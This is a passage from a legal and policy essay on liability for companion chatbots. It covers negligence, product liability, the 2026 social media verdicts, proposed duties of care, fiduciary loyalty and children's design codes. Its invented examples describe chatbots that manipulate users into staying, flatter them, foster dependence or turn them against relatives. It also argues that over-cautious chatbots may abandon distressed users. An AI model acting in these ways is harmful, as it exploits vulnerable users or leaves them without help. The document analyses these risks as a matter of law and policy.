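| 10 | $100 | Breach |

In practice a company will not know which row applies, but it can still use the formula by averaging the values it considers possible, weighted by their likelihood. If one death and ten deaths per million seem equally likely, the average is 5.5 and *PL* is $55, so the company owes the safeguard even though it may prove a waste of money. The company no longer owes it only if it gives the higher figure less than a one-in-three chance. Two honest experts could easily disagree by that much, and a jury would have to choose between them.

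The safeguard may also hurt people. If cutting users off makes some feel abandoned and leads to seven deaths per million, the net benefit falls from ten lives to three. *PL* is then $30, and omitting the safeguard is no longer careless. The claimant would do better to propose a gentler precaution, such as a chatbot that drops its affectionate persona, gives the crisis number and stays in the conversation.

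Judges seldom give juries the formula. They usually ask jurors what a reasonably careful company would have done, which lets them weigh the same factors without putting a price on a life. This is especially helpful for dependence, because there is no agreed monetary value for friendships that a user never formed.

### Design defects and missing warnings

Under strict product liability, a claimant must prove that a defect in the product caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts have hesitated to apply this rule to software because software is not a tangible good. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that in May 2025 a federal court in Florida let a design-defect claim against Character.AI proceed, so far as it arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check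 is clearly a defect in the app. An affectionate reply is harder to classify because it is an expression but also results from a decision to train the model to be affectionate.

States differ in how they decide whether a design is defective. Some use a consumer-expectation test, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in any foreseeable use. The test works well for dangerous messages, since ordinary consumers don't expect an AI companion to encourage suicide. But it works badly for dependence, because users have no settled expectations about how attached they will become, and some chose the product because they wanted an attachment.

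The alternative is a risk-utility test, under which the court weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. The argument usually centres on whether a safer design was feasible. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of American product liability law, normally requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative existed. California is more generous to claimants, who have been able to use either test since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Once a claimant there shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

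People suing over chatbots can often point to a safer design already on the market. OpenAI, for instance, transfers distressed users to less emotive models. Lists of prohibited harms will lead companies to build more of these designs. Once a company has built a version with memory off by default for Californian children, as SB 1119 requires, it can hardly tell a court in another state that such a version was infeasible. But it can still argue that this version is no safer overall, because a chatbot without memory may miss repeated mentions of suicide.

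A company may also be liable for failing to warn of a danger that it knew or should have known about and that ordinary users would not recognise. The statutory notice that a chatbot is not human probably doesn't count as a warning of this kind, because it mentions neither dependence nor the tendency of safeguards to fail in long conversations. The claimant usually has to show that a proper warning would have changed what they did, which is difficult for someone who was already attached to the chatbot. Under the *Restatement*, a company that gave a warning can still be liable for a danger it could reasonably have designed out.

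### The social media verdicts of 2026

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury applied negligence to product features that affect users gradually. The claimant was Kaley G.M., a 20-year-old who had used YouTube since she was six and later became a compulsive user of Instagram. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) lists autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and algorithmic recommendations among the features at issue. The jury found that Meta and Google had designed the two services negligently, and Good Morning America reports that it answered yes to every question about negligence and failure to warn. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and, because it found that the companies had acted with malice, another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta has to pay 70 per cent of both sums and Google the rest.

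According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), jurors had to decide whether Kaley's compulsive use of the two apps was a "substantial factor" in her difficulties, so she did not have to prove that the apps alone had made her ill. The companies pointed to abuse at home and to her therapist's records, which never listed social media as a factor. Her lawyers produced internal documents, one of which showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. Such documents are powerful evidence of foreseeability because they show what the company knew.

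The case closely parallels a claim about dependence on a chatbot. Kaley testified that she withdrew from friends and family as her use grew, and her case did not depend on any single post or video. Her lawyers focused on design partly because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Chatbot makers have a weaker claim to that protection because their own systems write the replies.

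The verdict is much less useful as guidance for other companies. It doesn't bind other courts, and because juries don't give reasons, an engineer can't tell whether autoplay alone would have been careless or only autoplay combined with notifications. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with Kaley on negligence and nine on damages, the minimum required in a California civil case. The verdict also does little to settle whether software is a product under strict liability, because the reported findings were negligence and failure to warn, although Michigan Public describes the verdict as treating the apps as defective products.

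The sums are trivial for the companies. Meta's $4.2 million share is about 0.002 per cent of the $217 billion in stockholder equity that the judge reported to the jury. But about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending, and the same award in every case would total $12 billion.

It is uncertain whether the verdict will stand. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the companies failed to have it set aside in June, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both had appealed by mid-July. A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' claims of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, could have shown whether another jury would agree, but it ended during jury selection. Meta settled at the end of October, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff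 On Eve Of LA Trial*, and Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026).

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay far more, $375 million, in a case about child predators on Facebook and Instagram. The jury found that Meta had breached state consumer protection law by misleading consumers about safety, so the case is a precedent for suing over false promises more than over careless design.

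### Proposals to put the duty into statute

Lawsuits come after somebody has been hurt. Nonnecke, policy director at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that Congress should instead require chatbot companies to "take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm" to minors. The group's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), published in November, proposes that companies demonstrate their care by testing their products for risks to minors and publishing the results, and that the duty provide a clear route to the courts when harm does occur. Nonnecke doesn't say whether the federal duty should replace state laws.

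Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, which strengthens the case for acting early. A company that can't pay damages has less reason to fear them, so tort law deters a struggling startup less than it deters Google. The group's other main example is less persuasive. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for children, found in October that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably refer teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The group argues that a duty of care with mandatory risk assessments would probably have caught this. A specific rule on crisis referrals, which several states already have, would do so at least as well.

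Of the federal bills with such a duty that Nonnecke cites, the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is the furthest along. A committee voted unanimously on 5 August to send it to the full Senate (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Its central provision would require companies to take "reasonable care", whenever they design or introduce a feature, to prevent or reduce certain harms to minors (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *Kids Online Safety Act*). The harms listed in the bill include suicidal behaviours, eating disorders, patterns of compulsive use, and depression or anxiety related to compulsive use that has "objectively verifiable and clinically diagnosable symptoms". KOSA thus combines an open-ended duty with a list of outcomes to avoid, and each company must work out which features to change. The requirement for clinical symptoms, like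 the damage requirement in negligence, leaves out a child who is isolated but not ill.

KOSA is mainly about social media. The Senate version also covers messaging apps, online games and video streaming services that minors are likely to use, but it is unclear whether an ordinary chatbot fits any of these categories. The House version is even less likely to cover chatbots, because it applies only to platforms whose primary purpose is sharing user-generated content and whose users can search for and follow one another.

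The House passed that version on 29 June as part of the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, which is unrelated to the European KIDS Act proposal. The House version replaces the duty of care with a requirement for "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms that omits suicide, depression and eating disorders. A separate provision would make chatbots disclose certain information to minors, according to *KIDS Act*, from Representative Cloud's office.

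Senators objected that the House package would displace state law. Maria Cantwell said it would have prevented the Californian social media cases, as Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reports. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the package as passed overrides state laws only where they conflict with it, lets states give minors more protection, and leaves state contract, tort and product liability law alone, which suggests that Kaley could still have sued.

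Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act of March 2026 explicitly applies a duty of care to chatbots. ArcaMax quotes its requirement that developers "exercise reasonable care" in designing and operating chatbots to prevent and mitigate "reasonably foreseeable" harms to users. The duty covers users in general, so it would protect lonely adults as well as children. Few of the state lists offer adults more than notices and crisis referrals. The draft also incorporates KOSA, and Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026) explains that this part would override conflicting state laws but allow stricter ones. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) finds that the draft as a whole would override certain state AI rules while permitting more protective ones, and that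 a general savings clause may preserve much other state law. Although Blackburn has promoted the draft as one national rulebook, companies would still face each state's own tort law.

### Would a general duty make companies too cautious?

Technology companies complain that they can't predict what a duty of care would require. In Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), an industry source said that the House bill's "reasonable" standard was more familiar and the duty of care less tested. Reasonable care is one of the oldest standards in tort law, but courts have rarely decided how much care a company must take to prevent anxiety or compulsive use. Other critics told Roll Call that platforms would respond to a duty of care by removing large amounts of lawful speech.

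Over-cautious chatbot companies could turn distressed people away. A company whose chatbot keeps talking to a suicidal user risks a lawsuit if the user dies. If the chatbot ends the conversation at the first sad remark, the company will rarely face a claim, because a person who went without comfort has little to sue over and the law seldom requires anyone to help. The Hand formula counts the loss to users whom a safeguard cuts off, but the company bears little of that loss, so it may install a safeguard that does more harm than good. People who use a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to at night are the most likely to lose out.

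The duty could also encourage surveillance. Dependence and worsening distress show up only across many conversations, so a company that wants to prove it took care has a reason to store those conversations, scan them for warning signs and perhaps have staff read them. Other companies may avoid studying their users, hoping to know less when a court asks what they could foresee. Some platforms might also adopt age verification to be sure of complying with KOSA, according to the Congressional Research Service, although neither version of the bill requires it.

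Supporters reply that other industries already operate under such a duty. *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Senator Blackburn's office, cites airlines, restaurants, theme parks and makers of coffee pots. Nonnecke points to cars and toys, industries that have remained large and profitable through decades of safety regulation, and adds that safety ratings led car manufacturers to compete on safety. These examples are good evidence that a duty of care need not destroy an industry, but weaker evidence for relying on a general duty alone, because car and toy makers also follow detailed federal standards that specify much of what they must do. Car makers also can't reduce their liability by excluding the passengers most likely to be hurt, whereas an AI company might be able to turn away vulnerable users.

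Nonnecke also argues that reasonableness would protect small companies, since courts would be unlikely to hold a startup to the same expectations as a large company. In the invented example above, if a startup has a tenth as many crisis conversations but the same engineering bill, its engineering cost per conversation is $100 instead of $10, and *B* is $130 instead of $40. That exceeds the $100 benefit, so the startup could leave the safeguard out, and its users would have less protection.

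Psychotherapy is a closer comparison than cars because therapists, like chatbots, talk to people in distress. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Critics predicted that therapists would avoid dangerous patients or break confidences too readily, and critics now make similar predictions about chatbots. In 1985 the state's legislature narrowed the duty to serious threats against identifiable victims and created a safe harbour, which protected therapists from liability if they made reasonable efforts to warn the victim and the police. Legislators could do the same for a chatbot's response to a suicidal user once they know which responses help, but they are much further from knowing what steps would protect a user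 from dependence.

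## Fiduciary duties and the duty of loyalty

A therapist can treat a patient competently and still wrong them by prolonging the treatment for the fees. If the extra sessions did no damage, the patient will struggle to sue for negligence, even though the therapist put their own interest first. Fiduciary law deals with this kind of wrong by requiring people who act on someone else's behalf, such as trustees, lawyers and company directors, to be loyal as well as careful.

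### What makes someone a fiduciary

Galoob and Leib's *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out* (2018) defines a fiduciary as someone with a certain kind of discretion, power or authority over another person's interests. That person, the beneficiary, has usually entrusted the fiduciary with something valuable, such as savings, a lawsuit or a secret. Beneficiaries depend on the fiduciary's judgement and often know too little to check it, so they can't easily protect themselves by contract.

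Courts treat some relationships as fiduciary automatically, including those between lawyer and client, doctor and patient, and trustee and beneficiary. *Friends as Fiduciaries* (Leib, 2009) explains that courts also recognise others case by case, where one person trusted another and was especially vulnerable to them. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 1924 that the origin of such trust may be "moral, social, domestic, or merely personal", so even a friend can qualify. In these case-by-case claims, the claimant must prove that the relationship existed and that they relied on it. By contrast, a lawyer who does business with a client has to prove that the deal was fair.

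Users of a companion chatbot resemble a fiduciary's clients in that they entrust the company with secrets and many hours of attention, and can't see how it has tuned the chatbot's persona. The comparison is weak on discretion, because the company doesn't manage its users' money or make decisions in their name, but only influences decisions they still make themselves. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that fiduciary duties depend on how a company markets and designs an AI system, how the system presents itself and how users actually rely on it. On this view, the chatbot's own statements can create the duty, so a company might owe loyalty to a lonely man because its chatbot keeps telling him that it only wants what is best for him.

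Courts may be slow to recognize new fiduciary duties, so these duties are more likely to come from a statute. The LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* noted in a 2019 debate that no court had yet identified an "information fiduciary" under judge-made law. Velasco, a scholar of fiduciary law, warns that extending this very demanding body of law into new areas often "does not quite work".

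### One feature under both duties

Fiduciaries owe a duty of care that resembles the one in negligence, and Leib notes that a claimant still has to show that carelessness caused an injury. But a fiduciary who profits from the position without the beneficiary's informed consent breaches the duty of loyalty even if the beneficiary lost nothing.

Suppose a companion app tests a new farewell on half its users (the figures here are invented). When a user types "goodnight", the chatbot replies that it was just about to tell them something. The average evening session lengthens from 40 minutes to 48, and the subscription renewal rate rises from 60 to 63 per cent. The share of users who say in a survey that they couldn't cope without the chatbot rises from 10 to 13 per cent. Nobody becomes ill, as far as anyone can tell, and the company gives the new farewell to everyone.

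A negligence claim would fail because no user can prove an injury. Under a duty of loyalty, the company's own test is most of the case. It shows that the company gained, that users became more dependent, and that the company knew both when it made its choice. The two duties also diverge in the other direction:

| What the company did | Negligence | Duty of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Released a farewell that raised renewals and dependence, with no provable injury | No liability | Breach |
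| Carelessly broke its crisis filter, gained nothing, and a user was hurt | Liability | Probably no breach |
| Added reminders about plans with friends, which raised renewals and lowered dependence | No liability | No breach |

As the last row shows, a duty of loyalty lets a company profit, but not by harming its users. A court therefore still has to decide whether dependence on this chatbot is bad for them. A company can also make the case harder to prove by measuring renewals and never asking about dependence.

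### From personal data to companionship

The Yale law professor Jack Balkin developed the best-known fiduciary proposal for technology companies, though Leib notes that Daniel Solove had suggested something similar in 2004. Balkin (2015) defines an information fiduciary as someone who, because of a relationship with another person, takes on special duties regarding information obtained through it. Companies such as Facebook and Google would owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Balkin bases these duties on trust and the information that users hand over, without equating the companies with doctors. He acknowledges in *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* that the industry's business model encourages companies to "surveil, addict, and manipulate" users. More than a dozen Democratic senators put the idea of information fiduciaries into the Data Care Act of 2018, which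 Congress never passed.

Balkin's theory clearly covers a companion chatbot that uses something a user confided months earlier to stop them cancelling their subscription. Flattery is a harder case, because a chatbot can flatter users without knowing anything about them.

In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), Richards and Hartzog target self-dealing more generally. Companies would owe loyalty to people who trust them with their data or "online experiences", so the duty would cover product design. In an earlier summary for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2020), they explain that the duty would also change legal presumptions about common design practices and help courts interpret other ambiguous privacy rules. For instance, a court could presume that a farewell designed to delay users is disloyal unless the company can justify it. In *Legislating Data Loyalty* (2022), they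 recommend that legislatures state one general duty and add narrower ones for situations where self-dealing is most tempting.

In 2025, Frei and Sparzynski applied fiduciary thinking directly to companion chatbots. They argue, as Fraser and colleagues report, that providers should have to act in users' best interests, because users are so vulnerable in digital settings that they can legitimately expect it. But a company might escape a duty based on expectations by warning users at every login not to expect this. Fraser and colleagues offer a second basis for the duty, which is that anyone who benefits from the reliance of less powerful people should owe them something in return. A warning wouldn't defeat this argument, because it doesn't change who has the power. The general duty of care that Fraser and colleagues favour would itself require companies to act in users' best interests, so it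 is partly a duty of loyalty.

### Loyalty in chatbot bills

Few legislators have taken up the idea. Public Citizen's tracker of state bills, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, had almost 90 entries in June 2026 and labelled only one "Duty of Loyalty", North Carolina's *S.B. 624* (2025). That bill was still in committee a year after it was filed, according to *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026). Senator Burgin introduced another North Carolina bill, *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), which went to the Senate's rules committee in May. Senator Batch tried to add a similar duty to a different bill through *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026), but the Senate tabled the amendment.

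The May bill has the structure that Richards and Hartzog recommend. Its general duty forbids companies from processing data or designing chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict with trusting parties' best interests", and in practice almost every user is a trusting party. Seven narrower duties follow, covering emergencies, emotional dependence, disclosure that the chatbot is artificial, influence, data collection, personalisation and the sharing of data with outsiders.

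The duty on dependence requires a company to maintain "reasonably effective systems to detect and prevent emotional dependence" and to rank a user's psychological well-being above "the platform's interest in user engagement or retention". This duty applies to chatbots designed for social connection, emotional support or long conversations that mimic human interaction, which probably includes ChatGPT. The duty on influence forbids a company from steering users towards results that are against their best interests. The invented farewell would probably breach both duties. Unlike most of the state lists, the bill protects adults as fully as children.

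The bill defines best interests as those affected by "the entrustment of data, labor, or attention". This specifies which interests count, but not how a court should judge what serves them. The bill also doesn't define emotional dependence. Its privacy rules make its loyalty rules harder to follow. Companies would have to remove identifying details from conversations before storing or analysing them, and chatbots used for mental health support would have to delete messages after 30 days. A company could hardly detect a dependence that took a year to develop if it had only a month of anonymous conversations.

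Virginia's SB 796 has a similar aim. Public Citizen describes the bill as curtailing emotional dependence for all users. The state Senate passed it in 2026, and the legislature carried it over to 2027.

### The critique by Khan and Pozen

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, criticized Balkin's proposal just as it was becoming popular. They agree with Balkin that the harms from dominant platforms call for legal intervention, but doubt that fiduciary law is the right kind.

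Their best-known objection concerns divided loyalties. Directors of a company incorporated in Delaware, as Facebook is, owe fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders, which Vice Chancellor Laster called "the standard Delaware formulation" in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). Addictive use is good for Facebook's revenue. Directors who made the site less addictive for the users' sake would therefore be acting against the stockholders. Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), sets out the four solutions that Khan and Pozen consider, and why each fails in their view:

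1. Directors could put users first, but this conflicts with the prevailing understanding of Delaware law.
2. Directors could serve both groups at once, because trusted companies keep their users. Facebook's persistent refusal to reform itself suggests that its board doesn't believe this.
3. Legislators could change corporate law, but Balkin had not asked them to.
4. Users could come second. The law would then be coherent, but the duty would achieve very little.

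Khan and Pozen also reject the comparison with doctors and lawyers. These professionals apply expert judgement to one person's problem and need sensitive information to do it. Facebook provides a communications network that could run without tracking anyone, but it has chosen to require users' data in exchange for the service. A patient also normally understands and approves the main terms of the relationship, but surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know that the company classified their interests and traits.

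Their last objection is political. They trace many of the harms to Facebook's business model and market dominance, which a fiduciary label would leave in place. The label might even protect both by persuading legislators that they had dealt with the problem and no longer needed to consider more radical measures, such as breaking companies up.

Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020). He extended the model to every business that collects information from users in return for services, whether or not the users pay, which makes it less dependent on the peculiarities of Facebook. He may also have partly conceded the point about corporate law, since Khan and Pozen report that in conversation he assumed directors' duties to stockholders would need curtailing.

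Tuch thinks this concession is unnecessary. Corporate law imposes its duties on directors, while Balkin would impose his on the company, so neither would owe loyalty to both stockholders and users. Directors must also ensure that the company obeys the law. If a statute required Facebook to be loyal to its users, directors would serve stockholders by making sure the company complied. Financial firms already operate this way. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock are Delaware companies that often act as fiduciaries for their customers while their directors answer to stockholders.

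Tuch has the stronger argument about corporate law. Khan and Pozen's point about incentives still holds, because a company that loses money by being loyal will look for the narrowest reading of the duty. Tuch answers that fiduciary law exists because people are tempted to serve themselves, and that a strict duty might force the changes to business models that Khan and Pozen want. But he accepts that legislators would have to define the duty's scope and strictness much more precisely than its supporters had done.

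### When the product presents itself as a friend

Many companion apps charge their users directly, so they don't have Facebook's conflict between users and advertisers. But they lose revenue when a subscriber makes friends, no longer needs the app and cancels, which a therapist would consider a success. Fraser and colleagues add that intimate conversations are commercially valuable as data, which gives companies another reason to prolong them.

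Some AI companies have a legal form that slightly reduces the conflict. OpenAI's main business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Directors of such a company must balance stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. But Delaware law does not let those people enforce this requirement, so users would still need a duty owed directly to them.

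The comparison with professionals suits chatbots better than it suited Facebook, because a chatbot responds to one person's problem and needs private details to do so well. Solove argues in TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* that companies whose products act as health advisers should take on fiduciary duties, much as doctors do. A companion that only offers friendship claims no expertise, so it is more like a friend than a professional.

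Leib argues that close friends should owe each other some fiduciary duties. The legal scholar Eric Posner, reviewing a later book by Leib in *Huck and Jim and Law*, replied that anyone who thinks the law should regulate friendship doesn't understand friendship. Leib also considers the objection that friends are equals who give and take and can leave whenever they like, whereas fiduciary law protects a weaker party. An artificial friendship lacks most of these features, so fiduciary law fits it better than it fits a real one. The company can read the user's secrets and discloses few of its own, the chatbot has no needs for the user to meet, and leaving may mean losing a persona that took a year to develop.

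Khan and Pozen's worry about the label becomes more serious for companions. If a company could advertise that the law requires it to put users first, people who already believe their chatbot cares about them would take this as confirmation. Legislators could ban companies from mentioning the duty in marketing or through the chatbot. American law already bars registered investment advisers from suggesting that the government has approved them.

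Balkin also hoped that the fiduciary model would help privacy laws survive First Amendment challenges, since states have long restricted what lawyers and doctors may do with clients' secrets. Khan and Pozen call this benefit "probably chimerical". The Supreme Court's decision in *NIFLA v. Becerra* supports their doubts, because the Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection. A duty that stops a company from selling users' confessions to advertisers is fairly safe from such challenges, but a duty that stops its chatbot from saying "I'll miss you" faces much the same objections as New York's list.

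### Surrender of profits

The most important remedy specific to fiduciary law is disgorgement, which requires a disloyal fiduciary to hand over the profit from the breach. Courts order it even when the beneficiary suffered no loss. Part of the reason, according to Leib, is that beneficiaries rely on fiduciaries so broadly that they can rarely state precisely what they should have received, so the fiduciary's gain is easier to measure than the beneficiary's loss. Disgorgement suits claims about dependence because a company can usually tell what a feature earned, even when nobody can price what its users lost.

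If the invented app has a million subscribers who pay $100 a year, the new farewell produces 30,000 extra renewals, worth $3 million. After $1 million in costs, the company would have to surrender $2 million. That may not deter it. Let *G* be the profit and *q* the chance that someone discovers and proves the breach. A company that only ever has to return the profit still expects to gain

(1 − *q*)*G*.

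With a one-in-five chance of discovery, this is $1.6 million. A court would have to take *G*/*q*, or $10 million, to remove the temptation. Punitive damages, which courts can also award against fiduciaries, could make up the difference. Private claims would be awkward to bring, because $2 million shared among a million subscribers is $2 each.

A court can also impose a constructive trust, under which the fiduciary holds wrongly acquired property for the beneficiary. In *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928), New York's highest court used one against a man who had taken a property deal for himself without telling his business partner. For a chatbot company, the property might be users' conversations or a model trained on them, although it is hard to see how a court would divide a model among users.

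Fiduciaries can also be liable for misleading opinions, which normally don't count as fraud. If a chatbot tells a woman that her sister doesn't really understand her and that she is better off talking to it, the remark is probably too much a matter of opinion to support an ordinary fraud claim, but she might have a claim if the company were her fiduciary.

North Carolina's May bill gives up part of the advantage of fiduciary law, because an individual may sue only after suffering an "injury in fact", which courts usually take to mean some concrete harm. That person may claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Only the attorney general could act against the farewell without showing that anyone was hurt. The bill mentions restitution and allows other appropriate relief, so a court might still order the company to hand over its profits.

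### Users who want what may harm them

Richards and Hartzog argue that loyalty means acting in people's best interests rather than obeying them. For adults, this can easily become paternalism. Obedience is also difficult, because a person's wishes can conflict. If a man sets himself a one-hour limit on Monday morning and then, at one o'clock on Thursday night, asks the chatbot to lift it, the company has to disobey one of his two requests. It could reasonably keep the limit until morning and then let him change it.

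Lawyers and doctors offer a partial model. The client or patient chooses the goal, and the professional gives candid advice and may refuse to take part in something harmful. A company could similarly provide a romantic companion to an adult who wants one, if it first disclosed what it knows about dependence and the fact that it earns more the longer people stay. Fiduciary law generally permits self-interested dealings when the client has given informed consent.

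The user's consent is worth little if the chatbot itself obtains it. A persona that pleads for more time together is using the very influence the duty is meant to control, so the request should appear on a plain settings page. The timing of the request also matters, because a user who has relied on the chatbot every night for a year is less free to refuse than a new user.

North Carolina's bill would require companies to prevent dependence even when the user consents to it. A housebound woman who knowingly relies on a chatbot for most of her conversation might therefore lose the chatbot, even if she has no one else to talk to. Users were distressed when OpenAI and Replika made their products less affectionate, which suggests that withdrawing a companion abruptly can also be against a user's interests. If a user is already dependent, a loyal company might have to keep the familiar persona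 available for a while, stop charging more for it, and use it to help the user find other companionship.

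## Children's design codes and the challenge that they are too vague

Paternalism is less controversial when the users are children, since few people would leave a thirteen-year-old to judge the risks of a companion chatbot alone. Britain has had a design code since 2020, which sets standards for online services that children are likely to use and centres on the child's best interests. California copied much of it in 2022. Federal courts have since blocked the most ambitious parts of California's version, some because they burdened speech and others because they were too vague for companies to know what they required.

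### How the British code works

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, wrote *Age appropriate design*, a code of fifteen standards, under the Data Protection Act 2018 and gave companies until September 2021 to comply. The code applies to commercial apps, games and websites that handle personal data and that under-18s are likely to use. According to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, the service need not target children, so the code covers a general-purpose chatbot that is popular with teenagers. The 2018 Act exempts "preventive or counselling services". A companion chatbot that only listens to a child's troubles probably doesn't qualify, though its maker might claim the exemption.

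The first standard makes the best interests of the child "a primary consideration" in design, a phrase from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Other considerations may count too, so a company can still make money from a service that children use. But IRIS Merlin reported that the draft code described commercial interests as unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy.

This standard alone would not help an engineer much, but five others make it more concrete:

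- Before launch, a company must assess in writing what it will do with children's data, why it needs to, how likely and how serious the risks are, and how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the ICO first.
- Privacy settings must be high by default.
- Profiling, which means analysing personal data automatically to evaluate or predict someone's behaviour, must be off unless the company has a compelling reason to turn it on. Any profiling needs safeguards against harmful effects.
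- A company may not use children's data in ways that evidence has shown to harm their well-being, or that official advice or industry codes reject.
- A company may not use nudges, designs that steer people towards a choice, to get children to give up more data or turn off privacy protections.

The ICO and the courts must take the code into account when they decide whether a company has broken data protection law, though departing from the code isn't in itself a breach. Fines for breaking that law can reach £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The code works like a general duty with an official commentary attached. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since put part of this idea into data protection law itself, by requiring services to consider what *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online* calls "children's higher protection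 matters", such as children's different needs at different ages.

### What the code reaches in a conversation

A privacy regulator can influence what children see because personal data "often drives the content", as Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, said in remarks published by the games trade magazine MCV. This is especially true of a chatbot with a memory. Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells a companion that her best friend has dropped her. Ten days later, when she tries to log off, the chatbot replies that it, at least, would never drop her. Under the code, the company has to justify keeping what she confided and using it to profile her, and has to show that this use isn't detrimental. The code's guidance advises companies to present the choice to continue in neutral terms, without suggesting that a child who leaves will miss out.

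Suppose the chatbot has no memory, but its maker has trained it to flatter everyone and to sound sad whenever anyone leaves. That choice doesn't depend on any particular child's data. The ICO could argue that the chatbot still processes personal data each time it reads and answers a child's message, which would bring every reply within the code. The ICO would then need evidence that this style of reply harms children, and most of the research on dependence shows only correlation.

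The standard on nudging seems more relevant to flattering companions, because the ICO's *Nudge techniques* forbids companies to exploit "human affirmation needs". But it forbids this only as a way to obtain data or weaken privacy settings. The 5Rights Foundation's *Five key changes introduced by the Age Appropriate Design Code* treats extending a child's time online as one way of extracting more data. On that view, a companion that pleads with a child not to leave is using an unlawful nudge, because the child confides more by staying longer. This reading is a stretch, since the standard refers to "options" that the child activates. Privacy law is also poorly suited to dealing with a single message that encourages self-harm, and Britain deals with harmful content mainly through its Online Safety Act.

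### The My AI inquiry

The ICO's most relevant case involved My AI, a chatbot that Snap built into its messaging app Snapchat. The ICO's *Other decisions* (2024) records that Snap launched it for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for everyone on 19 April. Snap produced its first impact assessment only three days before the launch, according to Anthony Collins' *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry*. The assessment's fourth version still listed the risks in a table without explaining how Snap had judged their likelihood or severity.

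The ICO opened an investigation in June and issued a preliminary enforcement notice in October. Its provisional view, summarised in *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), was that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. Snap submitted a fifth assessment on 22 November. According to Bird & Bird's *Snap My AI*, this assessment described the processing in much more detail and considered how generative AI differed from Snap's earlier technology, including whether My AI would handle more sensitive data. The ICO accepted this version in its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) and closed the case in May 2024 without a fine.

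The inquiry shows that a regulator can make a company assess a chatbot's risks more carefully, though in this case only after the launch. Snap had offered My AI to all its users for seven months before it produced an adequate assessment, and Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK. The ICO made findings only on Snap's duties to assess risks and consult the regulator, not on whether My AI's conversations served children's best interests or used their data to their detriment. Pinsent Masons notes that My AI remained open to scrutiny under other parts of data protection law.

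Companies have changed their products in ways that fit the code. Tubara's *UK Children's Code*, an anonymous guide, credits the code with private accounts by default for under-18s on Instagram, fewer night-time notifications on TikTok and no autoplay for teenagers on YouTube. The companies were under pressure from several governments at the time, so the code may deserve only part of the credit. All three changes are to settings, and none affects how a product talks to a child.

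### California's act in the courts

California's legislature passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act unanimously in 2022. Like the British code, it covered services that children were likely to access, whether or not the companies aimed them at children. Only the attorney general could enforce it, with penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for each negligent violation and $7,500 for each intentional one. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, sued in December 2022, long before the act was due to take effect in July 2024. The case has since gone through four main rulings:

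1. In September 2023 a federal district court in California blocked the whole act, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment.
2. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the block on the duty to assess and reduce the risk of children encountering harmful material. This duty regulated speech because companies had to give opinions on what content might harm children. The court lifted most of the rest of the block. The Supreme Court had just held in *Moody v. NetChoice* that anyone who attacks a whole law on free-speech grounds must consider its full range of applications, and the district court had not done so.
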